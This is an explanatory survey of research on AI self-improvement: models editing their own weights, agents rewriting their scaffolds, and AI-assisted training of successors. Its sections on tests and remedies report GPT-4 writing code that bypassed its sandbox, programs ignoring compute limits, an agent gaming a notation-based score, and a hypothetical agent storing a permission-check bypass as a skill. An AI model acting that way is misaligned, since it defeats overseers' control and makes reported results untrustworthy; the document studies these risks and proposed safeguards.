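AI systems can also improve in both these ways, for instance by storing notes or by rewriting the scaffold around a fixed network. They differ more from people in the genetic kind of improvement, because a changed network takes hours or months to produce instead of a generation. Engineers already produce new networks by retraining. To make such a change by editing its own weights, a network would seem to need the understanding that it mostly lacks.

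### The opacity objection

The objection is that a network with full access to its weights still has only a list of numbers. Programmers name variables, write comments and divide a program into parts so that other people can read it. Gradient descent only lowers the error, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the network. Recognising a word or carrying a digit may involve thousands of weights, each of which also does other things. Even a weight's position reveals little about what it does, since the units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the network's output.

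The number of weights is also a problem. At one weight a second, a person would need more than 850 years to read a network with 27 billion weights.

If the objection is right, a network gains little from access to its own weights, and self-improvement has to come from training runs or changes to the code around the network. Several groups have tested this since 2025.

### A model that writes its own lessons

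SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which MIT researchers developed in 2025, avoids the problem. *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, in The Brighter Side of News, compares it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains statements that follow from the passage and sometimes training settings such as the number of steps. A program then trains the model on those statements by ordinary gradient descent and tests it on questions without showing it the passage.

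An outer loop teaches the model to write better notes, called self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, the program keeps those that led to better answers, and the model trains to write more like them.

In a test of SEAL, a model with 7 billion weights answered about a third of the questions correctly before studying the passages, and training on the raw passages barely helped. With SEAL, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47%, according to Inc. Russia. On tasks that supply only a few examples, it reached 72.5%, nearly four times the baseline.

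The outer loop makes SEAL recursive in a narrow sense, because the model gets better at producing its own improvements. But repeated self-edits cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that performance on earlier tasks fell considerably as the updates continued. Each self-edit also takes tens of seconds of heavy computation.

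In SEAL, the model chooses its own training data, as a person chooses what to study, and gradient descent determines which weights change. The model never reads its weights, so SEAL does not answer the opacity objection.

### An edit to 0.016% of the weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT study by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, tested this more directly. The researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra edit other networks' weights without gradient descent, and they published the complete logs. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates the study to 2 November 2026.

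The main subject was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with about 800 million weights. It did badly at mathematics because it repeated the same stretch of reasoning until it reached its length limit. Astra had the weights, a Python environment and practice problems. It traced the looping to layers 15 and 19 and changed 64 columns of one weight matrix in each layer, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

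The edit removed what researchers call a direction. As a transformer processes a token, it passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own contribution. Some behaviours show up as a particular pattern across those numbers. An editor can find such a pattern by averaging the hidden states recorded while the model is looping, averaging those recorded while it is not, and subtracting one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction u. The edit then weakens whatever the layer's output matrix W contributes along u:

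new W = W − α u uᵀ W

Here α is the share to remove, and uᵀ is u written as a row. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer is about to add (5, 0). The component of (5, 0) along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. With α = 1, the edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), so the layer adds (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u.

The news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) gives the results:

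| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The share of MATH-500 answers that the model finished rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share it got right rose by about 40. The small model could already solve many of these problems, and the edit let it finish. When the researchers tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, mathematics scores did not improve significantly. That model's errors were ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which had no single cause that an edit could remove.

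The study also tested how much a model can learn from weights alone. Astra could name the video game that a small network had been trained to play. But it couldn't tell which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to flattering its user) until it could inspect their attention patterns, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026). In that paper's own experiment, a model had only the weights and couldn't run code or the network. The paper describes the model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors". *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that language models misread small image networks once someone shuffles the labels, which also suggests guesswork.

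So the useful information came largely from running the network and recording what happened inside it. This is closer to neuroscience than to reading source code, with the advantage that every part of the network can be recorded. A self-editing system doesn't have to read its weights as a programmer reads a program, though the opacity objection assumes it would.

### A model that edits its own weights

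Astra is far larger than the model it repaired. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself.

Each session starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems and receives its graded answers and a count of those that ran out of tokens. On each turn, it writes a short rationale and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, ask for answers to practice problems, or ask for the hidden states behind a piece of text. It is limited to 20 runs of the network and 200 runs of code. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, and rejects some easy shortcuts that would work, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number. During the session, the model reasons with its original weights, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

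The conversation restarts once it passes 90,000 tokens. Even at one token per weight, the model would need 300,000 such conversations to read all its weights, so it works from statistics and measurements.

Its main tool is the paired test. The edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, which removes differences in difficulty and some of the luck. For each problem i, d_i is the share of answers the edited model gets right minus the share the unedited model gets right. Over m problems, the estimated gain is the average of the d_i, and its standard error is

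SE = √( Σ (d_i − average)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Tests on a handful of problems can mislead an editor badly. For example, if four problems show changes of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, the average gain is 25 percentage points but the standard error is about 14 points, so the result could easily be luck.

In one early session, the diagnosis showed that 80.5% of answers hit the 4,096-token limit, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop. It compared hidden states from finished and unfinished answers and edited layer 56, where they differed most, then layer 48. Tests of these edits showed no reliable improvement and often showed harm. The model then guessed that the failure to stop began earlier in the network, estimated a direction at layer 8 from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it. All three tests of this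 edit were positive. On 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. The software tested each edit on 256 reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit or withdraw it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions.

| Session | Submitted edit | Accuracy on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|
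| (none) | Original model | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed and enlarged one direction in layer 63 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 is within the range of chance, but the other two are well outside it. The 48 layers in the last row use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory and gradually forgets the older parts. The model's explanation is that raising the setting makes those layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That 7.5-point drop is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy, so the model again seems to finish more often, with no sign that it reasons better.

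### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models in the family. They also damaged a copy of each model and asked the undamaged original to repair it.

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Fell from 40–50% to 0% in its own tests, then withdrew the edits | Stayed at 0% |
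| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to as much as 63.8% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The smallest model's code failed nine times out of ten, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The two middle models added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion-parameter model kept adding edits even though its tests showed that each one broke the model, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that made it produce garbled text.

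Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence for self-improvement is thin because each smaller model had only one complete session. Those sessions also allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, which makes every test slow. The 27-billion-parameter model did not succeed under that limit either. It succeeded only in sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which the smaller models never had. Its session under the same conditions as theirs does show better judgement, because it tested a bad edit and withdrew it.

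The repair task is a fairer comparison, because all four sizes worked under the same limits. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the normal weights, and the damaged copy solved nothing. The large model was told only that some values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it divided the largest weight in each matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model then capped every weight beyond 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others.

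Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes together lowered accuracy. The repair also raised accuracy on image tasks that were not part of the session from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

This is the best evidence against the opacity objection, because the model located a real fault by examining weights. But the researchers made the fault conspicuous. Noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread hardly affected the model's answers, so they chose a higher level that did, and any program that looks for outliers could have found it. The edit removed the noise but did not recover the original weights, which the repaired rows do not resemble.

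The 9-billion-parameter model had the same evidence. Its code printed the spread of every matrix in its own damaged copy, and one matrix had a spread about eight times that of any other, but the model did not comment on it. Both models had complete access to the weights, but only the larger one could use that access.

### Whether the gains accumulate

Recursive self-improvement needs each change to build on the last. Fan and colleagues plot accuracy rising from 57.2% to 63.8% over their eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights. The curve shows three separate attempts, each replacing the one before. Their results happened to come in ascending order, which has a one-in-six chance of happening if the order is random.

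A second paper from the same group, *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), does start each session from the weights the last one left. The 27-billion-parameter model did household chores in a text simulation and could edit itself between stretches of work, in breaks the paper calls nights. The agent often reasoned for so long that its reply was cut off, which wasted a step. On the second night it changed one matrix and kept the edit. Wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and completed tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. On the third and fourth nights it found nothing that helped and kept no further edits, but the earlier gain lasted.

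*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the edited model become the next editor. It used the same 0.8-billion-parameter model that Astra had repaired. The model receives a list of its weight matrices and picks one or two. It then receives some statistics and up to 64 values from them, and proposes a change, such as multiplying a block of weights. A fixed program tests the proposal on two batches of practice questions and keeps it if the number of correct answers rises by enough.

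In the best runs, GSM8K accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% and MATH-500 accuracy from 7.0% to 32.2%. One successful edit changed 16 numbers that control how quickly the first layer loses earlier information. So a model smaller than any that failed in Fan's sessions could improve itself once an outside program handled the formatting and decided what to keep.

Ordinary runs did less well. Ling and colleagues chose some runs in advance and tested them regardless of how they went. With the better of two ways of listing the catalogue, these runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. Such runs mostly stalled when they continued from already improved models, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

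The researchers also ran a version in which the editor kept its original weights and only the problem-solver changed. On average, it did about as well as the version that changed both. Under the definition of recursive self-improvement, this result matters more than any of the scores, because the changes made the model better at mathematics but no better at making further changes.

### Random edits as a control

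Scores alone can't show whether an editor understands its edits, since a blind search might find equally good ones. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MIT study included no random edits of the same size. Fan's paired tests don't settle the question either, because they compare an edited model with an unedited one. The large model's rejected edits are a partial answer, since they show that most changes don't help. But the best edit raised one setting by the same amount in dozens of layers, and a simple search over such settings might have found it.

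Ling and colleagues compared self-editing in their small model with random search, in which a program that drew edits at random replaced the editor. On GSM8K, random search reached 32.8% and self-editing 31.9%. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found nothing with an equal budget and reached 13.6% with about 70% more attempts. These figures come from the weaker way of listing the catalogue, and the researchers didn't test random search with the listing that produced the best scores.

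They also tried 352 single random edits for each test. On GSM8K, 24 did better than chance variation could explain and 78 did worse, and the best scored 22.3%. Astra had produced two edits for the MIT study. The simpler one, which set 256 columns to zero, scored about the same as the best random edit, at 22.0%, but the stronger one, which removed the direction, scored 66.9%. Astra's measurements of the hidden states therefore seem to have helped a great deal.

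The small model's edits look much less informed. When the catalogue listed layers in order, 62% of the model's valid edits went to the first layer listed. Many of the values it set were copies of a statistic it had just read. It explained one successful edit with "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence from a practice problem.

### Removing a fault and adding an ability

Repetition loops are unusually easy to fix. The small Qwen model failed to finish about 90% of its answers, and Ling and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of unfinished answers rose, so anything that interrupts the repetition brings out skill the model already had. The large gains in mathematics also come from a single family of models. In both the smallest and the largest model tested from that family, a successful edit changed how quickly some layers forget.

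A rising score may not mean better answers. Koltcov and colleagues had an agent edit a small mathematics model to raise its score on differential equations, which was based on comparing the written form of each answer with a reference. The score rose by as much as a factor of 2.5 on one type of equation because the agent found a way to match the reference's notation, but the share of correct solutions didn't change.

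Their other experiment comes closer to adding an ability. The same model sorted short comments into seven emotions very poorly, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.14. Edits raised its score on new comments to between 0.40 and 0.45, and the gain isn't explained entirely by the model giving valid answers more often. This is a real gain in skill, but it came from labelled data, as in ordinary training. The agent had 2,100 labelled examples, and a standard statistical method did about as well when applied to the rows of weights the agent had chosen.

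In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), models also wrote new tasks into a weaker model's weights. In most runs, the editing model showed the weaker model some worked examples, measured how they shifted its hidden state, and built that shift into the weights. The edited model then did the task without examples, about as accurately as after ordinary training on them, though less well when the wording changed. The weaker model could already do the task when shown the examples, so the edit made an existing ability permanent.

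The broadest test so far suggests that such successes are still exceptions. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives models 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers for simple tasks without running them, but they couldn't reliably patch a language model. They also couldn't reliably tell an impossible edit from a difficult one, so they couldn't judge when to stop looking for a solution.

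A network can therefore do something useful with its own weights even though they are opaque. Changes that are easy to test and can be reliably undone make up for much of the understanding it lacks, and measurement supplies some of the rest. The opacity objection still holds against the stronger hope that a model could redesign itself by reading its weights, as a programmer redesigns a program. It would be overturned if a model gave itself a skill that no prompt could bring out and no labelled examples had supplied, and then used the result to improve its next edit. None of these studies reports a model doing this.

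## Agents that rewrite the code around a fixed neural network

A language model can read its scaffold, the program around it, far more easily than its weights. People wrote the scaffold in an ordinary programming language, and language models are trained on a great deal of such code. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore kept the weights fixed and let the model rewrite the scaffold.

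Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, write such a system as

S = (W, C)

where W is the weights, which stay fixed, and C is the code, which can change. In each round the system reads C, usually along with records of its recent failures, and writes a modified version, C′. A test program runs (W, C′) on a set of tasks and scores it. If the score is good enough, the loop keeps C′, and the changed system can write the next modification.

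That last step could make the loop recursive. C includes the tools the system uses to edit code, so a better editing tool helps the system fix both other people's programs and its own. If the original system wrote every modification, the loop would be an ordinary search for good scaffolds, however much the scores rose.

### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to Gödel Agent

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. It takes a solution s to some task and a scoring function u, asks a language model L for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest:

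s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver is itself a piece of text, so it can work on its own code. Its score û is then the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Each new version comes from running the previous version on itself:

I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten ones and zeros. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings correctly. With GPT-4 as the model, average accuracy on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 often turned the improver into a better search program, such as one that kept its best few attempts and developed each further.

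One improved version also worked on five tasks it had not been optimised for. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

GPT-3.5 made the improver worse on average. Only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more, even though its starting improver scored 65%, higher than GPT-4's 61%. So the starting score didn't show which model could improve its own code. Zelikman and colleagues also caution that an improver can get better at puzzles without getting better at rewriting itself.

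Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, both solves tasks and modifies itself. Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

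In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested their agent on coding tasks because they expected an agent that is better at fixing other programs to also be better at changing its own code. Getting better at mathematics, by contrast, may not make an agent better at editing code. They used test scores to judge whether a change helped because proving in advance that it will help is impossible in practice.

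The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and a file editor that could only replace whole files. In each round, the loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The loop tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and if the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and is tested on 50 more. In the main experiment, the loop tested the most promising agents on 200 tasks in total.

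The archive keeps every working agent, not only the best. To pick parents, the loop computes a weight for each agent from its share of solved tasks, a, and the number of working children it already has, n:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the loop is almost as likely to choose the weaker one as a parent.

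The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents wrote an editor that could replace part of a file, made several attempts at each task and had a model choose among them, and used records of earlier attempts when making new ones. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. It produced a new agent about every four hours on average, mostly slower than expected for a scaffold edit.

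Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-modification added the other 11 points, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on recursion. The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad edit made all later edits harder. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so differences of ten points are probably not due to chance.

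The share of new agents that could still edit code bears more directly on recursion. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% in a version where the first agent made every change. Both versions had an archive, so the difference seems to come from the modified agents becoming better at producing working successors.

The new scaffolds helped other models by widely varying amounts. The best SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the best Polyglot scaffold, which the loop had selected using OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. That scaffold may mostly have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

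### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it picks parents or manages its archive of agents. Its rule for picking parents favours agents that score well themselves, but a good parent is one whose descendants score well. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, for example, scored below their own parents.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the rule to account for this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine's measure as clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45% and its children score 42%, while another scores 40% and its children score 48%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule favors the first agent if both have the same number of children, but a clade measure ranks the second higher. The drawback is that the loop has to produce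 and test some of a clade's members before the clade can be judged.

Hyperagents (2026), from a group that includes some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers, goes further by making the rules for modifying an agent part of the editable code. The agent and its improver then develop together, while the weights stay fixed. Such a system fits the definition of recursive self-improvement more closely than one that only gets better at fixing bugs, because it can directly change how it makes later changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Hyperagents and Gödel Agent with gains across several domains.

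### Adding weight updates

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Hexo Labs, describes a system that changes both C and W. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Claude reads complete logs of the model's work, then either rewrites the model's scaffold or starts a training run that adjusts its weights. In the experiments, Claude worked on the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training.

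| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (1,500 divided by the run time) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Restoring missing values in gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

These results don't show how much of the extra gain required training. The weight changes came after the scaffold changes, so the combined version had more rounds of work. On the legal task, the training runs also scored the model's programs on the test cases themselves, so 70.1% is a poor guide to performance on new cases.

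Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold can provide. Their gene-data example doesn't support this well. The trained model added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and replaced negative ones with zero. Anyone could put those lines in a scaffold, though the scaffold loop didn't find them. The graphics-chip result is more persuasive, because training cut the run time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after changes to the scaffold had achieved little.

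SIA is also not self-improvement as defined here, because the improver is a separate model that never changes. Hebbar and colleagues propose training the improver as future work.

### The ceiling set by fixed weights

In SIA, scaffold changes alone stalled on all three tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a general argument for why such loops level off. Suppose quality has a maximum B, the system starts at V₀, and round t adds a gain of g_t. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

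g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + … ≤ B − V₀

If a system starts at 0.2 and can't exceed 0.8, at most twelve rounds can add 0.05 each. Over enough rounds, the gains must shrink towards zero.

This assumes that B is constant. It is if the system keeps searching the same set of possible changes, but new code might widen that set. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a script that isolates tests from one another and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check repairs it couldn't check before, although its weights are the same. The paper compares this to a craftsman getting better tools while his hands stay the same.

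The argument then depends on two unproved assumptions. The first is that new code can widen what a fixed model can reach. The second is that W still sets a limit on what the model can achieve with any code it can write. If both hold, progress with fixed weights must eventually level off, but it need not slow down steadily before then.

How much this matters depends on how high the final limit is. Python can express any computation, so the limit comes from the model's ability to find the right program. Human progress with nearly unchanged brains suggests that a fixed learner can become much more capable by improving its tools and methods.

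The distinction between W and C is also not always clear. SIA's scaffold for the legal task included a small statistical classifier that learned from examples, so some of what the system had learned was in C. If an agent's code trained a new language model and switched to it, the agent would have replaced W by editing C.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models revise their repairs to 55 software bugs over four rounds and measured the gains. For the stronger model, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But solved bugs left no room for further gains, and the remaining ones were harder, so the decline might have happened without any ceiling. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved version to the next, as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools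 existed.

Shrinking gains wouldn't prove that improvement has a ceiling. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. This can't happen on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, but it could happen with a goal that has no maximum.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% also doesn't show whether new code lets a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Making several attempts and choosing the best one can raise a score without expanding the range of tasks the model can solve. A better test would keep the model fixed and give it progressively better scaffolds: first no tools, then the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write and keep tools. At each step, researchers would count the tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts. If better scaffolds raised that count, new code would have expanded the range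 of tasks the model can solve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed this experiment but did not run it.

Adding copies doesn't remove the limit. Choosing the best answer from several agents can do no better than the best answer any of them can reach. A vote could beat each individual agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. For 23 of the 55 bugs, a majority of the 30 agents built from the two Claude models failed, so many of their failures overlapped.

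### When the test is not the aim

The test program determines which changes are kept, so a loop improves only what the test measures. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules. Automatic tests replace the user's judgment, but a program can pass them without doing what the designer wanted.

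In STOP, for example, the scoring program counted matches between predicted and true labels and divided by the number of strings. One improved program returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement, and its reported accuracy exceeded 1,000%. This kind of error can occur if the software compares every prediction with every label. With 24 strings, that makes 576 comparisons, and if half of them match, the formula gives 288/24, or 1,200%.

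Zelikman and colleagues also found that when they didn't strictly enforce limits on computing, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop tended to select them. GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed its sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted programs) in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts to improve the starting program. A comment in one such program gave efficiency as the reason. Adding a warning did not lower the rate.

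Selection can inflate scores even when no program exploits an error. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose among agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set wasn't simply easier. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

The test itself may also be wrong. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried their scoring program on 50 repairs already known to be correct, and it rejected 23, so a loop that relied on it would have thrown away good changes.

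Some errors affect later rounds too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task and stores the trick as a reusable skill. Deleting the original log doesn't remove the skill, and a later model may learn the same habit from work that used it. Another risk arises in SIA, where the scaffold and the weights both adapt to the same test. Hebbar and colleagues warn that they may score well together but fail when either one changes.

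### Proposed remedies

The simplest protection is to keep the test program and its answers out of the system's reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents that solved the tasks couldn't see the hidden tests, but the model that diagnosed their failures could. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign that answers had leaked into the code. They suggest that future systems could include a part that can evaluate and stop the rest, and that the agent can't modify.

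Testing an agent on new tasks helps to expose code changes that only suit the old ones. Zelikman and colleagues measured STOP's progress on puzzles that the loop had not used for selection. New tasks lose their value if developers keep using them to choose systems, so a long-running loop needs a steady supply. Zhang and colleagues propose letting the tasks develop alongside the agent, which would also stop it from specialising in one benchmark.

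*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends making safety checks part of selection. A loop could then reject any agent that bypasses permissions, whatever its score. The paper also calls for independent approval of changes and a record of where each one came from. If a change later turns out to be harmful, developers would need that record to find every descendant that inherited it, because restoring the original file would fix only one agent.

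Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want outside auditors to monitor the scaffold as well, checking whether a system is extending its own tools even if its weights haven't changed. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for new assessments after events in training, so a system that gains abilities by rewriting its code could go unexamined between assessments.

All these remedies are harder to apply when a system can revise its own improvement procedure. With a fixed test, the system can become very good at something that only resembles the aim. But if it can rewrite the test, it can raise its score by making the test easier instead of improving the agent.

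## Neural networks that design and train their successors

Rewriting a scaffold doesn't change the network's weights. Getting past the limits those weights set requires training a new network or training the old one further. AI companies do this in a loop. They choose a research question, write code, run small experiments, extrapolate the results to a large model, train that model, evaluate it and deploy it. The deployed model then helps with the next round.

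By 2026 language models did some of the work at every step:

| Step | What AI does | What people still do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Proposes ideas within a given topic | Pick the topic and the measure of success | Minutes per idea |
| Write code | Writes most of it | Review it | Minutes to hours, plus the review |
| Run small experiments | Launches, debugs and interprets them | Build the test and set the budget | Minutes to a day each |
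| Extrapolate | Repeats promising tests at larger sizes | Decide which results to trust | Days to weeks |
| Train | Adjusts existing models unaided | Commit the hardware for full-sized runs | Days for an adjustment, months for a full run |
| Evaluate | Runs tests and grades answers | Decide what counts as good enough | Hours to weeks |
| Deploy | Does much of the engineering | Approve the release | Days to weeks |

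The developer of an open model for mathematics and web search rated its own use of AI in the model's technical report, *ZGCM-1* (2026). According to this self-assessment, AI plans and carries out experiments and deployment by itself, within goals that people set, but mostly follows procedures that people specify when designing architectures and learning algorithms.

### Choosing a question and writing the code

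A researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) proposes testing whether a system is truly self-learning by telling it to develop a superintelligence and seeing whether it can break that goal into smaller tasks. He says today's models can't, so people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

Agents can already make many of the research decisions within a topic. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as agents and gave each a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. In each round, one agent proposed a change to a network's design, two others checked the mathematics and the novelty, and another wrote the code. People had chosen the topic, the starting design and the three measures of success, and had ruled out any design that took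 20% longer to train.

The team trained 63 designs in 80 rounds and found the best in round 68. It scored 1.04, on a scale where the starting design scores zero. A second team without the scientific backgrounds reached 0.54 in round 22 and never improved on that score. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Writing code is the step that AI has changed most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. But Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers must check the code line by line, because the model too often invents something that doesn't work. Human review has therefore become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

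### ASI-Arch and its 1,773 small experiments

The best-known attempt to automate the middle of the loop is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues built to design linear-attention networks (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, 2025). Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for ordinary attention but only doubles it for linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory.

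In each cycle, one agent reads summaries of earlier designs and notes from about 100 papers by human researchers, then writes a new design and its code. A second agent trains the network and repairs failed runs. A third compares the result with similar designs and records the findings. The score that guides the search gives equal weight to the improvement in training error, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design.

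A network can cheat at predicting the next token by using information from later tokens. The software therefore rejects any design whose training error falls more than 10% below the baseline. Before a design advances to larger models, another check alters later tokens in a text to see whether this changes anything computed for earlier ones.

| Stage | Weights per model | Designs trained | Result |
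|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet, a human design |
| Verification | 340 million | About 150 | 105 set a new best in the researchers' own comparison |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 5 | 4 beat Mamba2, a stronger human design |

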